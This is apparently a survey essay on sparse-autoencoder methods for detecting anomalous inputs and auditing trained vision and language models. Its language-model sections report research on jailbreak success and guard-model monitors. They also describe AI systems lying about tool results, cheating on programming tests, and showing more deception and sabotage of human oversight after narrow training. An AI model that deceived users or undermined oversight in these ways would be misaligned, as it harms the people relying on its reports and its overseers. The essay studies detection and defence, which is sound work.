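A medical study from June 2026 did involve a person. Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, tested a detector on endoscopy images, retinal scans and microscope images of tissue. For each class, they take the 20 SAE latents with the highest averages, add up their decoder directions and scale the sum to length 1. This gives one concept vector v per class. They then add a multiple of v to the final activation h of a new image and measure how much the logit of the predicted class, ℓ, changes:

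Δ = ℓ(h + βv) − ℓ(h).

A large increase in the logit suggests an anomaly. The method works because the vision transformer normalises the final activation before it computes the logits. In a simplified version with two neurons, the network scales the activation h to length 1, and the logit is the first coordinate of the result. A normal activation of (4, 1) already points mostly along v = (1, 0), so adding v gives (5, 1) and raises the logit only from 0.970 to 0.981. For an unusual activation of (1, 4), adding v raises the logit from 0.24 to 0.45, an increase about 20 times as large. Without the normalisation, adding v would change the logit by the same amount for every image, so the method could not detect anomalies.

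| Images | Training images | Concept vectors | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Endoscopy | 2,400 | 79.6 | 84.1 |
| Retinal scans | 63,520 | 93.7 | 90.2 |
| Tissue | 75,237 | 95.3 | 93.5 |

In the table, the concept vectors have higher AUROCs on the two large datasets and a clearly lower one on the small dataset. Another detector came close on tissue images, with an AUROC of 94.7. Chhetri and colleagues attribute the endoscopy result to poorly learned concepts, even though they first trained that SAE on a separate collection of endoscopy images. They didn't test whether a simpler vector, such as the class's average activation, would work as well as the SAE's, so the gain could come from the score rather than the directions, as in SAID.

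To find out whether the latents mean anything to a doctor, the researchers grouped the validation images that most strongly activated each latent. As outliers, they added anomalous images that the network had confidently assigned to the same class even though the latent was almost inactive. A blinded clinical expert described what the images in each group had in common and picked out any that didn't belong.

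The expert consistently found shared features, such as the opening of the pylorus (the outlet of the stomach), the opening of the appendix, and bile or stool staining. The expert also identified the outliers and noted that they lacked these features. These descriptions are better evidence of understanding than a language model's judgment, because they are in terms a doctor would use.

However, the results are purely qualitative and come from one expert, with no count of successes and failures. The researchers didn't compare them with results from groups of images for single neurons, which might also have shared clinical features. The outliers were also the easiest cases, since the researchers chose images that barely activated the latent. A specialist might well spot a diseased image among healthy ones without help from an SAE. A more demanding test would show doctors an ordinary alarm and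 the labels of the latents that triggered it, and measure whether they identify the problem more often than with the image alone.

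## Tests on unusual text in language models

Unlike an image classifier, a language model has no list of classes that defines which inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). Its training text covers much of the internet, including misspellings, poetry and computer code. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, points out that when training data is this broad, categories of meaning have no clear boundaries and nobody can verify that a category was missing from the data.

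Researchers therefore narrow what counts as normal. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, did this for guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Existing guard models have been trained on so many kinds of misbehaviour that it is hard to find a new kind to test them on. Feng and colleagues trained their own on data that left out certain failures, such as an assistant lying about whether a tool worked, and then tested them on those failures. The guard models caught 39% on average. Adding two OOD detectors, one based on Mahalanobis distance and the other on how improbable a language model rates the text, raised this to 45%. The failures were new only to the safety training, because the underlying models had already been trained on text about lying and flattery.

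### A small model that had never seen a typo

Suresh and colleagues went further and controlled all the training text. They trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain practically no typos. The model reads one character at a time so that a typo doesn't also change how the text is divided into tokens, as it would in a model that reads whole words or pieces of words.

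They then added typos to a chosen share of the words by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or changing capitals. For each layer, they trained an SAE on the original stories and counted how many different latents were active anywhere in a passage. With a typo in every word, layer 6 had nearly 30% more active latents than with no typos, and the increase was almost proportional to the share of words with typos.

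Suresh and colleagues call the extra latents spurious, meaning they represent concepts the text doesn't contain. The count alone doesn't prove this, because typos also make the text more varied. A simple story repeats the same words many times, and typos can turn each "the" into a different string. That variety might be enough to activate more latents. An earlier experiment makes it less likely that this is the whole explanation. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) cut ordinary text into short pieces and shuffled them, which hardly changes which words a passage contains. The shorter the pieces, the more latents were active, especially in the middle layers.

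### The energy score

A simple count treats a latent that is active on every other character the same as one that is active once in a million. The energy score also takes rarity into account. Suppose latent i is active on a share pᵢ of the training activations, independently of the others. The surprise of an event with probability p is −ln p, so the latent adds −ln pᵢ to the total surprise when it is active and −ln(1 − pᵢ) when it is not. Switching it on therefore changes the total by

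−ln pᵢ + ln(1 − pᵢ) = ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

Suresh and colleagues use this quantity as the latent's weight. They multiply it by the latent's value zᵢ, so that strong activity counts for more, and add the reconstruction error:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + ∑ᵢ zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

Here s is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, so the first term is about 1 for a typical activation.

Take a common latent that is active 20% of the time and a rare one that is active 0.1% of the time. Their weights are ln 4 = 1.39 and ln 999 = 6.91. In this example, a typo raises the squared error by half and weakly activates the rare latent:

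| Part of the score | Correct spelling | With a typo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normalised error | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Common latent, value 3 in both cases | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| Rare latent, value 0 or 0.5 | 0.00 | 3.45 |
| Energy | 5.16 | 9.11 |

The rare latent adds almost as much to the energy as the common one, even though its value is only a sixth as large. A latent that is active more than half the time has a negative weight, so extra activity in it lowers the energy. The error term can still reveal a concept that has no latent in the SAE.

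Dividing by s is meant to put the two terms on a similar scale, but the mean energy of the original stories is 527.9. If the first term is typically about 1, nearly all of that energy comes from the latents. Suresh and colleagues don't report the two terms separately, so it is unclear how much the reconstruction error contributes.

### How far typos raise the energy

With typos in half of the words, the mean energy in layer 6 rose from 527.9 to 568.7, or by about 8%. How useful this is for detection depends on how far the two distributions overlap. Suresh and colleagues give no overlap figure for 50% typos, but they do give AUROCs for 20% and 80%:

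| Score | 20% of words with typos | 80% of words with typos |
|---|---:|---:|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

At 20% typos, the energy scores of clean and misspelled passages overlap considerably, and the clean passage has the higher energy in nearly one pair out of five. At 80%, the overlap almost disappears. A threshold two standard deviations above the mean for clean text then catches 99.8% of the misspelled passages and wrongly flags 2.3% of the clean ones. The scores are averages over whole passages, so these results don't show that the method could find a single typo in an otherwise clean story.

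The energy score does better than Mahalanobis distance in both columns, but the SAE's directions may not be the reason, because the scoring formulas also differ.

Changes in style also raise the energy. The mean energy was 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare, which is higher than for stories with typos in half of the words. An alarm therefore means only that the text is unfamiliar.

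In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 80% of the words raised the mean energy of the stories from 771.8 to 858.9, but the distributions overlapped more than in the small model. Suresh and colleagues think this is because Llama's training data contained many typos. Typos in 75% of the words still lowered Llama's accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3% on a set of exam questions chosen to be absent from training data, while the number of active latents rose by about 10%. An input can cause errors even if similar inputs were in the training data, which is another reason why "in the training data" is a poor definition of normal.

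### Successful and failed jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Suresh and colleagues tried 9,938 jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B. A second language model judged the replies and counted 4,571 attempts as successful. The researchers examined the SAE code for the last token of each prompt and selected, from 65,536 latents, the 100 whose activity correlated most with success. On average, 10.2 of these were active in successful prompts and 5.3 in failed ones.

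Part of this gap arises because the researchers chose the latents for their correlation with success. Even if no latent were related to success, some would be active more often in successful prompts by chance, and the best 100 out of 65,536 would show a gap. The selected latents are active in about 7.6% of the prompts on average. With latents that common and this many prompts, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 1.7 latents, compared with the observed 4.9. There is probably a real difference, but it is smaller than the averages suggest. Choosing the latents on half of the prompts and counting them on the other half would have removed this bias.

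The difference may also have nothing to do with being out-of-distribution. The comparison includes no ordinary prompts, so it can't show that successful jailbreaks are further from normal text than failed ones. The successful prompts may ask for different or milder things, and the 100 latents may represent those topics.

The signal is weak for individual prompts. A classifier that used only the number of additional active latents was right 67.8% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "failed".

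Suresh and colleagues also retrained Llama to move its codes for successful jailbreaks towards the average code for failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the success rate fell from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on general exam questions. This is good evidence that activations in that layer affect whether the model refuses. But the retraining changed the whole code, so the result doesn't show that the 100 selected latents caused the successes.

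### Two correlations that seem to disagree

The correlation between the energy score and Mahalanobis distance was only −0.07 on clean passages and passages with 20% typos. Suresh and colleagues take this as a sign that their score captures something Mahalanobis distance does not. But in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, the number of previously unseen SAE latents correlated at 0.99 with Mahalanobis distance.

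The two figures measure different things. Suresh and colleagues correlated the scores of individual passages, while Johnston and colleagues correlated AUROCs, which can match even when two detectors rank individual inputs differently. Comparing AUROCs also makes energy and Mahalanobis distance look similar, because both do much better at 80% typos than at 20%.

The correlation between energy and Mahalanobis distance also depends on the size of the shift. It was 0.66 at 80% typos, where a strong correlation is expected because both scores are high for nearly all misspelled passages and low for nearly all clean ones. One can estimate this effect by assuming that the two groups are equally large and that each score follows a bell curve with the same spread in both. If the scores were unrelated within each group, the reported AUROCs would then imply correlations of about 0.24 at 20% typos and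 0.75 at 80%. The actual correlations are lower, and both imply a correlation of about −0.4 within each group. If these assumptions are roughly right, the two scores rank individual passages differently, and combining them might work better than using either alone.

The formulas give some reason to expect this. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021), which detects linguistic anomalies layer by layer, notes that Mahalanobis distance also measures surprise, assuming the activations follow a multivariate normal distribution. The energy score treats latents as independent and adds up their values, so it can be high just because a familiar concept is very strong. A latent that is active 20% of the time adds 13.9 at a value of 10, about as much as one that is active 0.1% of the time adds at a value of 2. Johnston and colleagues' count excludes the more common latent if it has ever been active on the reference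 data, however strong it is now.

The SAEs also had different training data. Suresh and colleagues trained theirs only on clean stories, so it could not learn a latent for misspelled words and represented them with latents for other things. Johnston and colleagues used an SAE trained on the original Llama. That SAE probably had latents for many things absent from their small set of trusted prompts. It was also a top-k SAE, in which an unseen latent can usually become active only by displacing another one.

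Typos change the text throughout a passage, whereas the planted anomalies changed a name in the prompt and the rule for answering. Neither experiment varied the score, the SAE and the kind of shift separately, so we can't tell how much each one matters.

### Safe text as the reference

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, compared detectors on raw activations and SAE codes more systematically. For each of six language models, they used about 206,000 safe examples as reference data and tried to flag harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. One of their detectors groups the codes of the safe examples into clusters and measures how far a new code is from the nearest cluster centre, using only the latents that are most often active. The table gives the average AUROC over the five larger models:

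| Score | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|
| Distance to a cluster centre | Raw activations | 0.692 |
| Distance to a cluster centre | All SAE latents | 0.806 |
| Distance to a cluster centre | Most common SAE latents | 0.904 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Raw activations | 0.893 |
| Mixture of bell curves | Raw activations | 0.903 |

The SAE made a large difference to the score based on distance from a cluster centre, although the detector in the first row also learns its own transformation, which may have worsened its results. Without an SAE, the last two scores did nearly as well as the best SAE version, probably because they already account for how neurons vary together.

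Chen and colleagues then added two kinds of harmless text that the reference data lacked. The AUROC of the detector in the third row fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across the six models. It was below 0.5 in three of them, so harmless text often looked more anomalous than harmful text. Adjusting the score within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, raised the AUROC to at least 0.96. However, the adjusted detector relies on labelled examples of the kind of text it is supposed to find, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect an unforeseen problem.

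### Following latents from layer to layer

A company that offers a banking assistant may want it to reject questions about cooking, which are perfectly normal text. In this case, the owner decides what counts as normal, and nobody needs to know what was in the model's training data. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, detect text outside a permitted domain by recording which latents tend to follow one another from layer to layer. They use Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and publicly available SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer. The method has four steps:

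1. At each layer, average the SAE codes over all tokens of the text. Remove latents that are very common in general text, and keep the ten with the highest averages.
2. In the permitted texts, count how often latent i in one layer occurs together with latent j in the next. Call this count C(i, j), and let N(i) be the sum of C(i, j) over all j.
3. Estimate the probability of each transition as p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α)/(N(i) + αD), where D is the number of latents and the small constant α keeps unseen transitions from having probability zero.
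4. For a new text, average −ln p(j | i) over all 100 pairs of active latents in each two neighbouring layers, and then over the layers.

Suppose latent i is active in 100 permitted texts, and ten latents in the next layer are active each time, so N(i) is 1,000. If latent j is one of the ten in 90 of those texts, then with α = 0.01 and D = 16,384, the transition from i to j contributes 2.6 to the average. A transition from i that never occurred in those texts contributes 11.7.

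Shaheen and Mendelson compared this with a likelihood ratio. That method trains a copy of the language model further on permitted text, and then compares the probabilities that the original and the copy give to a new text. These are the AUROCs:

| Test | Transitions, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Newsgroup posts against four other collections | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
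| One news category against the others | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Assistant requests (ROSTD) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Assistant requests (SNIPS) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The first two rows each average four tests. Following latents clearly helps only with news categories. It does worst on CLINC150, where the permitted domain consists of 150 narrow types of request, from banking to mechanical instructions. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the latents are too coarse to tell so many types apart. A domain this varied also permits many transitions, so few would look unusual.

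To test whether the order of layers matters, they tried a simpler score, the share of a text's latents that had ever occurred in permitted text at the same layer. Its average AUROC on the news categories was 0.845, compared with 0.916 for pairs of latents from neighbouring layers and 0.913 for latents from three layers in a row. But the simpler score is a weak baseline, because many latents will occur at least once in a large set of texts. Scoring single latents by how often they occur would be a fairer comparison.

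Shaheen and Mendelson also replaced the latents with the 32 strongest neurons in each layer. With another method of modelling the transitions, the average AUROC on the news categories was 0.753 for neurons and 0.912 for latents. The same method still reached 0.906 in a separate test with 32 latents, so the different number of units doesn't explain the gap. However, these neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes have no special role, so the test provides little evidence about MLP neurons. Shaheen and Mendelson also didn't test Mahalanobis distance, which would have used the raw activations without picking out individual coordinates.

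This method lets people look up automatically written labels for the latents in each transition. Shaheen and Mendelson did this for some of the detector's mistakes. When business news was the permitted domain, the detector accepted a technology article about the computer maker Gateway's quarterly loss. One transition led from a latent for acquisitions and financial transactions to one for events and figures in finance. These labels describe the article sensibly, and many readers would also classify it as business news.

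Other labels are less helpful. With science and technology as the permitted domain, the detector accepted a business article about Microsoft's instant-messaging software, and two of the listed transitions led to a latent labelled as electron interactions and superconductivity. The transitions listed for each article are also the least probable among its active latents, so they raised the anomaly score the most and can't explain why the score was low enough for the detector to accept the article.

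## Searching trained models for concepts nobody expected

The detectors described so far score inputs, so they can miss a shortcut that ordinary inputs trigger, such as a common watermark. An audit instead checks the concepts the network has learned. The auditor lists the concepts, ranks them by some sign that a concept doesn't belong, and inspects those at the top. The results depend heavily on which sign the auditor chooses.

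### Comparing units by the images that excite them

DORA, the method of Bykov and colleagues, looks for units that are unlike the others in their layer:

1. Divide a collection of images into n blocks, and take from each block the image that excites unit i most. Alternatively, have an optimiser generate n such images from noise.
2. Run these images through the network and average the response of every unit in the layer. This gives a response vector rᵢ with one entry per unit.
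3. Compute the distance between each pair of units, d(i, j) = √((1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ))/2). It is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.71 if they are perpendicular.
4. Apply a standard outlier detector, such as the local outlier factor, to the distances.

The blocks in step 1 make the result less dependent on a few extreme images. In the classifier ResNet18, for example, the image with the highest output for "Siberian husky" belongs to the class "dogsled", apparently because it shows several dogs at once.

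Suppose a layer has four units. Each row of this table is the response vector of one unit:

| Top images of | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Watermark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dog unit | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wolf unit | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat unit | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Watermark unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The dog unit is 0.19 from the wolf unit and 0.42 from the cat unit. The watermark unit is 0.71 from all three, so it is the outlier.

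This test can miss a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several concepts. If the fourth unit responded to dogs as strongly as to watermarks, the dog unit's vector would become (3, 2, 1, 3). Half of the fourth unit's top images would show dogs, so its vector would be (1.5, 1, 0.5, 3). The distance between the two vectors would be only 0.17, less than the distance between dog and wolf. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure doesn't account for polysemantic units.

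Unexpectedly small distances can also reveal a fault. ResNet18's outputs for "broom" and "safe" should have little in common, but each responds strongly to some of the other's top images, and those images share a watermark.

### Planted digits and watermark detectors

To test the method, Bykov and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on 200 classes of ordinary photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits. They checked whether an outlier detector could pick out the ten digit outputs from the distances alone. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 100 runs. "Pairs" is a simpler version of the distance that uses only the two units' responses to each other's images, and "layer" is the version described above. The second column uses the correlation between two units' activations on ordinary images, without selecting top images.

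| Outlier detector | Correlation | Real images, pairs | Real images, layer | Synthetic images, pairs | Synthetic images, layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Angle-based | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Feature bagging | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Isolation forest | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| One-class SVM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
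| Average | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Using top images improves the average in most versions, but the choice of outlier detector matters at least as much. A one-class SVM (a method that draws a boundary around the bulk of the data) scores perfectly with plain correlations. Someone auditing an unfamiliar network has no labels to find the best combination with. The test is also easy, since white digits on black look nothing like photographs and each digit output was trained to recognise its digit. A watermark detector that a network learned by accident may be much less distinct.

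Bykov and colleagues then searched the final feature layers of four public networks, using synthetic images and the local outlier factor:

| Network | Units | Outliers | Chinese-character detectors reported among them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 6 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | 4 |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 10 | 1 |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 2,048 | 6 | 0 |

The first three networks were trained on ImageNet, which has no class for watermarks. To test the ResNet18 neuron, the researchers added random Chinese characters to photographs. The neuron separated the marked photographs from the originals with an AUROC of 0.94, the highest in its layer. Its nearest neighbours by DORA's distance measure also responded to the characters. The network tended to classify the synthetic images for this group as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom", and earlier research had linked the carton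 class to Chinese watermarks.

Most of the outliers were not character detectors, though. In CLIP, the strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to detect rare but natural concepts.

The list of outliers is also incomplete. DenseNet121 has a neuron that detects Latin text with an AUROC of 0.84, but it made the list only when the researchers flagged 3.5% of units instead of 1%. After they retrained the whole network on chest X-rays, the neuron still detected text, with an AUROC of 0.81. This doesn't show that the X-ray diagnoses depend on that ability.

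The nearest neighbours in ResNet18 suggest that DORA may also miss a fault because many units share it. If dozens of units detect characters, they have one another as neighbours and no longer look isolated. Bykov and colleagues note that DORA may fail when a fault is widespread.

### Using DORA with other directions

All of these units are neurons, channels (groups of neurons that apply the same filter across an image) or class outputs. But Bykov and colleagues define a unit as any function that turns an input into one number, so a projection onto a direction and the value of an SAE latent would also be units.

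With a rotated set of directions, only step 1 changes the result. Let mᵢ be the average activation over the top images of direction i, and let the rows of V be the directions. The response vector is then rᵢ = Vmᵢ. If V is a rotation, cos(Vmᵢ, Vmⱼ) = cos(mᵢ, mⱼ), so the comparison in step 3 is the same as on the raw neurons. The choice of directions affects which images represent each unit, but not how DORA compares those images. (This holds for synthetic images. With real ones, Bykov and colleagues first rescale every unit, which breaks the equality.)

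SAE latents should help with polysemantic units, because the images that most activate a latent for watermarks alone would all be watermarked. But response vectors made of sparse codes may have few active latents in common, so many pairs would be close to the maximum distance of 0.71, leaving an outlier detector little variation in distance to work with. One way to avoid this is to use the latents to choose the images, then compare the images' average neuron activations. The number of comparisons also increases, from about 131,000 pairs for 512 neurons to about 2.2 trillion for the 2.1 million latents of the SAE that OpenAI trained on GPT-4o.

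### Concepts that often accompany a class

A concept can be undesirable without being an outlier. About 75% of the ImageNet photographs labelled "leatherback sea turtle" show a beach, which is an ordinary concept for an image model to represent. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) look for such concepts by measuring how often each one appears with a class and whether the class can be recognised without it.

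They train an SAE on the activations of a CLIP model. Each latent also gives a rough map of where its concept appears in an image. For every class and concept, they compare CLIP's confidence P in the class for the whole image, for the image with the concept's region masked out, and for that region alone:

- Necessity N is the average of P(whole image)/P(without the concept).
- Sufficiency S is the average of P(concept only)/P(whole image).

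The alignment score is (N + S)/2. Suppose CLIP's confidence in "sea turtle" is 0.28 for a full photograph, 0.20 with the shell removed, and 0.25 for the shell alone. The score for "shell" is then (1.40 + 0.89)/2, or about 1.15. If the confidence is 0.27 with the beach removed and 0.18 for the beach alone, "beach" scores about 0.84.

Concepts that score well above the class's average count as targets, and the rest as context. A context concept is a bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for all context concepts. Choi and Lim recovered the known link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds, a collection in which most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. They also found links in ImageNet that nobody had annotated, such as those between objects that often appear together. On six labelled collections, their SAE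 was better on average at predicting which concepts an image contains than two methods based on automatically written captions.

Because the bias criterion is relative and most latents will have almost no activity in any given class, nearly every class will have a few latents above the threshold, even in a fairly balanced dataset. The criterion can also miss rare concepts. For example, a watermark on 1% of a class's photographs hardly raises the watermark latent's average activation for that class, even if a classifier relies on the watermark completely whenever it appears.

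The result also describes the dataset as CLIP represents it. It shows which shortcuts a classifier could learn from the photographs, but finding out which ones it did learn requires examining the classifier.

### Concepts that would correct a mistake

One way to examine the classifier is to look for changes to its activations that would correct its errors. If it relies on backgrounds, it will misclassify some water birds photographed on land, and the easiest way to correct such an error is to add the concept "water" to the activation. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a score. Computing the score requires the correct class of each image, but no labels for backgrounds or other possible biases.

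For each class, they describe the activations with about ten non-negative directions, which they find by matrix factorisation. They then take the images that the network got wrong and move each activation a in the direction that reduces the error L most quickly:

a′ = a − d∇L(a),

where d is the size of the step. The network's weights stay the same. For each concept, they compute two numbers:

- E_FN is the share of missed members of the class in which the concept is active after the step, minus the share in which it was active before.
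- E_FP is the share of images wrongly assigned to the class in which the concept was active before the step, minus the share in which it is active afterwards.

The bias score is the average of the two changes. Suppose the step raises the share of missed water birds in which "sea" is active from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10. Among land birds mistaken for water birds, it lowers the share from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10. The score for "sea" is then (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. "Webbed feet" should change less, because missed water birds usually have webbed feet already and land birds don't.

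Vitry and colleagues treat a score above 0.55 as a sign of bias. In a network trained on Waterbirds, more than 80% of the pixels in the patches that most activated such concepts were background, on average. To test whether the network used these concepts, they removed them from the activations without retraining. The worst group is the combination of class and background, or of class and gender, on which the network is least accurate:

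| Accuracy | Original | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds, all images | 82.1% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA, all images | 95.3% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| CelebA, worst group | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

On Waterbirds, removing the flagged concepts helped the worst-performing group, while removing the same number of random concepts did not. This is good evidence that the network relied on the flagged concepts. The comparison doesn't show that the factorised directions are better than neurons, because the random concepts came from the same factorisation.

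In CelebA, a dataset of portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the known bias is gender. The results are less certain because accuracy after random removal varied by 17.9 points either way. The flagged concepts were only weakly correlated with gender and seemed to represent the shape and length of hair, a plausible shortcut that the dataset's gender labels don't describe directly.

The threshold of 0.55 may also produce false alarms. In networks trained on coloured digits without any bias, no concept scored above 0.7, which leaves room for scores above the threshold. Finally, the method relies on the network's mistakes. If every photograph available to the auditor has the usual background, the network may make too few to reveal the shortcut.

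### Concepts with strong weights

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for shortcuts in the connections between concepts. They use a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all the MLPs of a vision transformer at once. Each latent reads one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The connection from latent s to a later latent t is

w(s→t) = (∑ₗ Dₛₗ) · Eₜ,

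where Dₛₗ is the vector that s adds at layer l, Eₜ is the encoder direction of t, and the sum covers the layers between them. Chen and colleagues choose a latent t that strongly affects the class and compare each connection with how often s and t are active together in images of that class:

| | Often active together | Rarely active together |
|---|---|---|
| Strong connection | Causal concept | Spurious concept |
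| Weak connection | Concept that many classes share | – |

In a transformer trained on ImageNet, this method identified "graffiti" as a spurious concept for freight cars and "bird feeder" as one for hummingbirds. Earlier research had found both shortcuts with other methods.

Chen and colleagues' criterion contradicts Choi and Lim's. Choi and Lim would call "beach" a bias because beaches appear in most sea-turtle photographs. If the network also has a strong connection from "beach" to "sea turtle", Chen and colleagues would classify the beach as *causal*. They assume that the images show how often concepts really occur together, and they combine three collections of photographs to make this more likely, but all three could contain the same bias.

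A strong connection between latents that are rarely active together may also be an artefact. Chen and colleagues point out that interference between overlapping directions can produce large weights between unrelated concepts. When they draw their map of the network, they therefore multiply each weight by how often the two latents are active together. In a test on CLIP, removing the ten most important concepts for a class lowered accuracy from 60% to 22% when they ranked concepts by these adjusted weights, but only to 48% when they used the raw weights. A "spurious" concept needs an unusually large raw weight to make up for the rare joint activity, and interference can produce the same pattern. Removing "graffiti" and measuring the effect on freight cars would help show whether the model uses the concept or the large weight comes from interference.

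A removal test on Waterbirds used a classifier built on CLIP. Removing latents that were important only for water backgrounds or only for land backgrounds raised accuracy on water birds over land from 48% to 71%. SAEs of the same size and sparsity reached 53% and 56%. Because the experiment started from images already sorted by background, it tested the removal of a known shortcut and doesn't show how well one can discover an unknown one.

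### Language models before and after further training

A language model has too many concepts for anyone to inspect them all, so auditors often compare two versions of a model and look only at what changed. Wang and colleagues did this to study emergent misalignment, in which GPT-4o gives malicious answers in general after being trained on bad advice in a narrow area. They ranked the SAE latents by how much their average activation had risen after this training.

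A large increase doesn't prove that a latent causes the behaviour, so the researchers tested the top 1,000 by steering, which adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while it writes. They looked for latents that made the original model malicious when added and the retrained models less malicious when subtracted, with at most 10% of answers incoherent, and selected ten. The strongest was latent 10, the "toxic persona", and most of the next few concerned sarcasm or satire.

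Wang and colleagues labeled the latents by examining the texts that activate them most. The texts for number 10 were mainly quotations from morally questionable characters and, in chat data, prompts that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. The most active words often had no obvious connection to the concept, so a label based on single words would have missed it. Steering gave further evidence, as adding number 10 made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas adding a sarcasm latent did.

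The activity of latent 10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. This result is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had used some of the same models to choose the latent. In a better test, they varied the share of bad examples in the training data. The latent's activity rose substantially at 5% bad examples, although the model still gave no malicious answers in their evaluation. Malicious answers appeared at 25% for health advice and at 75% for computer code.

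The rise at 5% is an early warning if the model has a fault that the evaluation misses; otherwise it is a false alarm. An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that a model can have such a fault. They trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests, and it too gave no malicious answers in the main evaluation. But latent 10 was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of human oversight.

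Some models trained on answers written by people became incoherent and gave a number of harmful replies, but latent 10 was hardly active in them. The researchers think this was a different effect. A monitor that tracked only latent 10 would not have flagged these models.

### Auditing without knowing the behaviour

These experiments started from a known behaviour, a way to grade it and prompts that elicit it. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking with only the training data as prompts, leaving out the misalignment questions. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked among the top 100 of 2.1 million. Someone reading descriptions of those 100 might well have noticed them. However, the steering tests needed a behaviour to measure. Wang and colleagues also expect the change to be harder to find after longer and more varied training.

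*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, comes closer to a blind test. According to Wang and colleagues, some teams in the exercise used SAEs to identify a problem they did not know about in advance and traced it to the training data.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) follows Wang and colleagues' method but also looks at the latents that became *less* active. It takes the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases in each domain, using a comparison that cancels out changes due only to subject matter. The researchers then choose among these latents by reading automatically written descriptions. They give priority to increases in latents for jailbreaks, toxic content, deception or mockery, and to decreases in latents for refusals, safety advice or empathy. This is a sensible way to study a known problem,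 but it reduces the chance of finding an unknown one, because a latent with a harmless or baffling description is unlikely to be chosen even if it changed the most.

A fixed SAE may also lack latents for something the model learned later. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, addresses this by continuing to train the SAE and checking which latents change most, though it is presented as preliminary work. Another option, described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, is to train a crosscoder on both models from the start.

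AI companies have begun to include such comparisons in their safety assessments. Anthropic used one to track how behaviour linked to awareness of being tested changed during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on "white-box model diffing". The company also lists SAE latents among its practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

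### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs often perform worse than simpler methods in direct comparisons. Besides the 113 classification tasks in which SAE latents brought no improvement, Peng and colleagues cite a comparison by Wu and colleagues on 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including a linear classifier and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the SAE did. Prompting and further training also steered the model better. After results like these, a team at Google DeepMind lowered the priority of SAE research.

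Peng and colleagues reply that all these tasks start from a concept somebody has already named. They argue that SAEs are most useful when the concept is the answer to the research question, as in "What do the headlines people click on have in common?" A concept counts as unknown here if the researcher could not have specified it in advance, even if it is a familiar idea such as surprise. Unlike a classifier trained on labelled examples, an SAE supplies a long but finite list of candidate concepts, and researchers can test each one.

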